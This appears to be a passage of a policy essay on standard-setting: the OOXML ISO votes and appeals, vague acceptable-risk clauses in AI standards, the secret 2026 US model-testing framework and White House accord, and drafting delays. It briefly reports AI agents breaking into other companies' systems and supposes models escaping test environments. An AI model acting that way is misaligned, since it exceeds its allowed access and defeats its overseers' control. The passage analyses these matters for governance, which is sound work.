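The draft had to pass both the usual ISO and IEC voting tests. The table combines the results in Cover Pages' *Vote Closes on Draft ISO/IEC DIS 29500 Standard* (2007) with those ISO (2008) announced after the second ballot.

| Ballot | Participating members in favour (minimum 66.7%) | All votes against (maximum 25%) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
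| September 2007 | 53% | 26% | Failed both tests |
| March 2008 | 75% | 14% | Passed both tests |

The first ballot narrowly failed one test, which allowed at most 25% of votes against. Microsoft's *Strong Global Support for Open XML as It Enters Final Phase* (2007) counted 51 countries in favour, or 74% of the votes, which implies about 18 against. If one of those 18 had abstained, the share against would have been 17 out of 68, exactly 25%. The ballot failed the other test, which counted only participating members, by much more. The percentage in favour fits a split of 17 to 15, in which case five opponents had to change sides for it to pass. In the second ballot, the same 32 votes would have split 24 to 8.

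The committee had also grown from its original 30 members to 41 participating members by the close of the ballot. In *ooXML*, an email to fellow members of the Internet Society, Leenaars (2007) noted that about 14 of the original 30 had voted no. If 15 members voted no in total, only about one of them was among the 11 newcomers.

This pattern is consistent with supporters having recruited countries to vote yes, but it does not prove that they did, and Leenaars's count was informal. The two-thirds test offers little protection if countries can join the committee shortly before the ballot.

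Recruitment alone could not have got the standard approved, however. If the 14 original opponents had all voted no again, OOXML could have won at most 27 of 41 votes, or 65.9%, just below two-thirds. For it to pass, some of them had to change their vote or abstain, and most of the dispute is about what happened between the ballots.

Countries had sent 3,500 comments with their first votes. Removing duplicates left just over 1,000 issues for a meeting in Geneva from 25 to 29 February 2008. Five eight-hour days would have allowed less than two and a half minutes for each. The delegates discussed the issues that countries had marked as priorities, such as accessibility and date formats, and voted on the rest without discussion. Countries then had 30 days to change their original votes.

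ISO says the result changed because the revisions satisfied enough of the opponents, which is probably true of some of them. But Mackie (2008), in *OOXML Reaffirmed, ISO/IEC Reject Appeals*, reports doubts about whether members had enough time to see the final revisions before they voted, or saw them at all. Members who had not read the revisions could hardly judge whether their comments had been addressed.

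Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed. The chief executives of ISO and IEC advised that the project had followed the rules and that the national bodies' votes had decided the outcome, according to a document quoted by pbokelly (2008). On the ballot paper published by Groklaw (2008), members of ISO's technical board could vote either to drop each appeal or to set up a conciliation panel to look into it.

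None of the appeals won the two-thirds support from the boards needed to proceed, according to ISO's announcement in *ISO and IEC Reject OOXML Appeals* (2008). An appeal could therefore fail even if most board members wanted it investigated. Six national bodies, including South Africa's, responded by questioning ISO's relevance, according to Mail & Guardian's *SA joins ISO dissent over Microsoft decision* (2008).

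OOXML may have been a good format, but its approval was weak evidence of that, because few voters could have checked the final text.

More than 45,000 people signed a petition against the standard, according to EDRi's *OOXML* (2007), and none of them had a vote. Giving them one would have risked making the same problem worse, since a large company can recruit individuals at least as easily as countries. Giving countries several months to review the revised text would have helped more. ISO could also have barred any country that joined after a project began from voting on it as a participating member. An appeals panel from outside ISO and IEC would have helped too, because the boards were judging a process that their own organisations had run.

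### Standards that set no level of acceptable risk

OOXML's supporters had to win over countries that had already voted no. A committee can avoid such a fight by choosing words that nobody has a reason to oppose. Under Article 9 of the AI Act, providers must reduce the remaining risk of a high-risk system until it "is judged to be acceptable". The phrase does not specify who judges, and in practice the provider does so first. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is just as open, since it "does not prescribe risk tolerance".

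A standard can repeat such phrases and require providers to record their reasons. This is better than nothing, since a provider that has to write down its reasons may notice that they are poor. But a careful provider and a reckless one can both meet the standard, so it doesn't help customers tell their products apart.

In the best defence of this approach, Bisconti and Galisai argue that the science does not yet support general thresholds. Models can often score well on benchmarks by matching surface patterns rather than understanding the task. Language models can also cause harm through complicated interactions with prompts and tools, which a single score will not reveal. New models also lack the accident records that engineers use to estimate how often a bridge or a brake will fail. A threshold set today could therefore give false assurance, and companies would optimise for it.

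This is a good argument against writing one number into a standard for all AI systems, but a much weaker one for requiring no measurable commitments from companies. Bisconti and Galisai themselves suggest several requirements that do not depend on a shared threshold. A provider could state which functions it has and has not tested, and decide in advance which changes to the model will trigger a new assessment. Where nobody knows a safe threshold, it could release the system to a small group first and watch for harm before expanding access.

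They also suggest that providers report how uncertain their results are. Suppose two companies each say that their triage software catches 98% of seriously ill patients. One tested it on 500 such patients and caught 490, so the true rate probably lies between about 96% and 99%. The other tested it on 50 and caught 49, so its true rate could plausibly be as low as 90%. A standard that required these ranges would show this difference without setting a minimum rate. A hospital, or the regulator for medical software, could then decide that 90% was too low.

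Without access to JTC 21's minutes, outsiders often cannot tell whether a clause is vague because the science is immature or because the members disagreed.

Votes for consumer groups and unions might make this problem worse. They could help to reject a vague draft, but the committee would then need a number that even more groups could accept, and it might well settle on another flexible phrase. A duty to answer would be more useful if it required drafters to say what a company would have to do to fail the clause. If they cannot give an example, the clause probably has no effect.

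Until a health regulator or some other authority sets a level for its sector, each provider chooses its own.

### The private American talks of 2026

Providers already set their own standards for much more than acceptable risk. *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* (Cofone, 2026) argues that companies, rather than regulators, increasingly set the standards for measuring their own AI systems. The United States went further in this direction in 2026, when the government negotiated privately with the largest developers.

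In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of NIST, test their models before release. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated similar agreements from 2024. In June, President Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to give the government early access voluntarily. He had cancelled an earlier signing because he disliked the text and did not want to endanger America's lead over China, according to Fortune (2026).

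By July, officials and companies were discussing voluntary standards for new models. The standards would set benchmarks and timelines and clarify who could use the models at home and abroad, according to *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026). By early August, officials had completed the resulting framework for government review before release.

The White House decided not to publish its framework for testing AI models. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) notes that companies outside the process, researchers and allied governments would have to guess at the rules. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

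The companies that helped shape the framework had marked up a draft, but officials did not let them scan or photograph the final version, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September, so attendees had to rely largely on memory to tell which of their comments had changed it. The final text had no process for public reporting of incidents, although an OpenAI agent had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

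The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose risks to national security, but Axios' *Scoop* (4 August 2026) found no clear definition of either condition. One person familiar with the talks summed up the definition of a frontier model as "you know what I mean". The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. Nvidia, whose chief executive favours open models, took part in the meetings, but nothing public shows whether it asked for the exclusion.

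The June order classified the process for measuring models' hacking abilities, which was justified because publishing such tests could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass. This does not explain why the definition of a covered model also had to be secret, since smaller developers need it to know whether the rules apply to them. Nolan (2026) reports that critics worried Washington was quietly deciding who would get a head start in the AI race.

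The talks were followed by a public agreement. On 29 September, Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and keep it from hacking other systems
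- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord creates no legal duties. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would police each other. The signatories promised to meet regularly to establish standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns because competitors would be coordinating.

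On 3 December, officials met the six signatories: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates they agreed on. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have "minimum internal standards" for the controls and aims to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

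The companies moved impressively fast, going from a signature to a deadline for hiring auditors in about two months, while JTC 21 has needed years for a single standard. An outside auditor can also find problems that a company's staff have missed or prefer to ignore.

But the companies will write the standards that their auditors use. The accord appoints no common auditor and prescribes no single test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Suppose one company delays a release if a model escapes its test environment once in 1,000 attempts, while another accepts one escape in ten. Each could pass an audit against its own minimum internal standard.

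A vote in a standards committee would not help outsiders here, because no committee received the text. Outsiders would first need a right to read it. The government could publish everything except the classified tests and then answer comments, as NIST did with its draft guidelines on the misuse of powerful models. The administration's task force is due to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, among others, for a report due within 120 days of 4 October. That deadline falls at the start of February, just after the one for the companies' internal standards.

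Legislators could do more, because a law would also bind companies that prefer not to sign. Crowell & Moring point to a requirement for safety audits in Illinois and a new process for validating AI auditors in California. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent evaluation. The companies have agreed in principle to outside audits, so they would find it hard to argue that a law requiring them is unworkable. They could still object to a law that sets a level their models must meet.

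### Drafting times and the pace of AI models

Companies and governments have reason to avoid the committees because they are slow. The AI Act itself had trouble keeping up with the technology. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Lewis and colleagues recount that legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during that time because the original proposal assumed products with a specific purpose.

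The standards took even longer. EN 18286 gained legal effect 41 months after the Commission's first request, although the project itself took only the last 24 months. The table shows the project's last nine months alongside events at the leading AI companies.

| Time in 2026 | EN 18286 | Advanced AI models |
|---|---|---|
| January | Fails its first vote | |
| May and June | Goes through its formal vote | Leading American developers agree to government testing, and the White House orders a voluntary review |
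| July to September | Awaits citation | Meta becomes the third large developer to disclose that a model breached another company's systems; OpenAI releases Astra, the first model to reach its highest level of cybersecurity risk |
| October | Gains legal effect | The six companies begin to carry out their accord |

The delay probably did little harm to EN 18286, because it deals with procedures, and a company can handle complaints the same way whatever model it sells. A standard that prescribes a test is more vulnerable to delay. Suppose a committee began writing a bias test in 2024 for software that ranks job applicants' CVs. By the time the test had legal effect, some vendors might be selling agents that search for candidates, contact them and conduct the first interview. Such an agent could rank CVs fairly enough to pass the test but never contact anyone over 50.

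This creates a dilemma for drafters, because precise tests become outdated quickly and vague procedures stay current by demanding little. One solution is for the main standard to require providers to run the tests on a separate list, which a smaller group would keep current without reopening the rest of the text. Bisconti and Galisai propose something similar for stress tests, which they want providers to update regularly as new kinds of attack appear. JTC 21's planned risk catalogue could also work this way if the committee can revise it quickly.

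The updates would need good information about what goes wrong. Lewis and colleagues argue that the Act should at first be a framework for learning, in which authorities, companies and affected people share what they discover about applying it. If a regulator found that hiring agents were ignoring older candidates, the people who maintain the list of tests should hear about it within weeks. If the finding stayed in a confidential report that they never saw, the outdated test would remain in place.

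More voters would probably slow the work further, and more drafting time would delay a standard that is already late. The October 2025 measures saved time by postponing comments, but they also allowed CEN and CENELEC to publish standards with flaws that reviewers had already found. A modest first edition with a fixed revision date would be safer.

Outsiders would gain more from a right to demand an early revision. Anyone could submit evidence that a system passed the standard's test and still caused the harm the standard was meant to prevent, and the committee would have, say, three months to answer publicly. If the committee refused to act, a government could take the same evidence to the Commission under Article 11. The Commission could then withdraw the legal benefit from the outdated clause while the committee wrote a new one.
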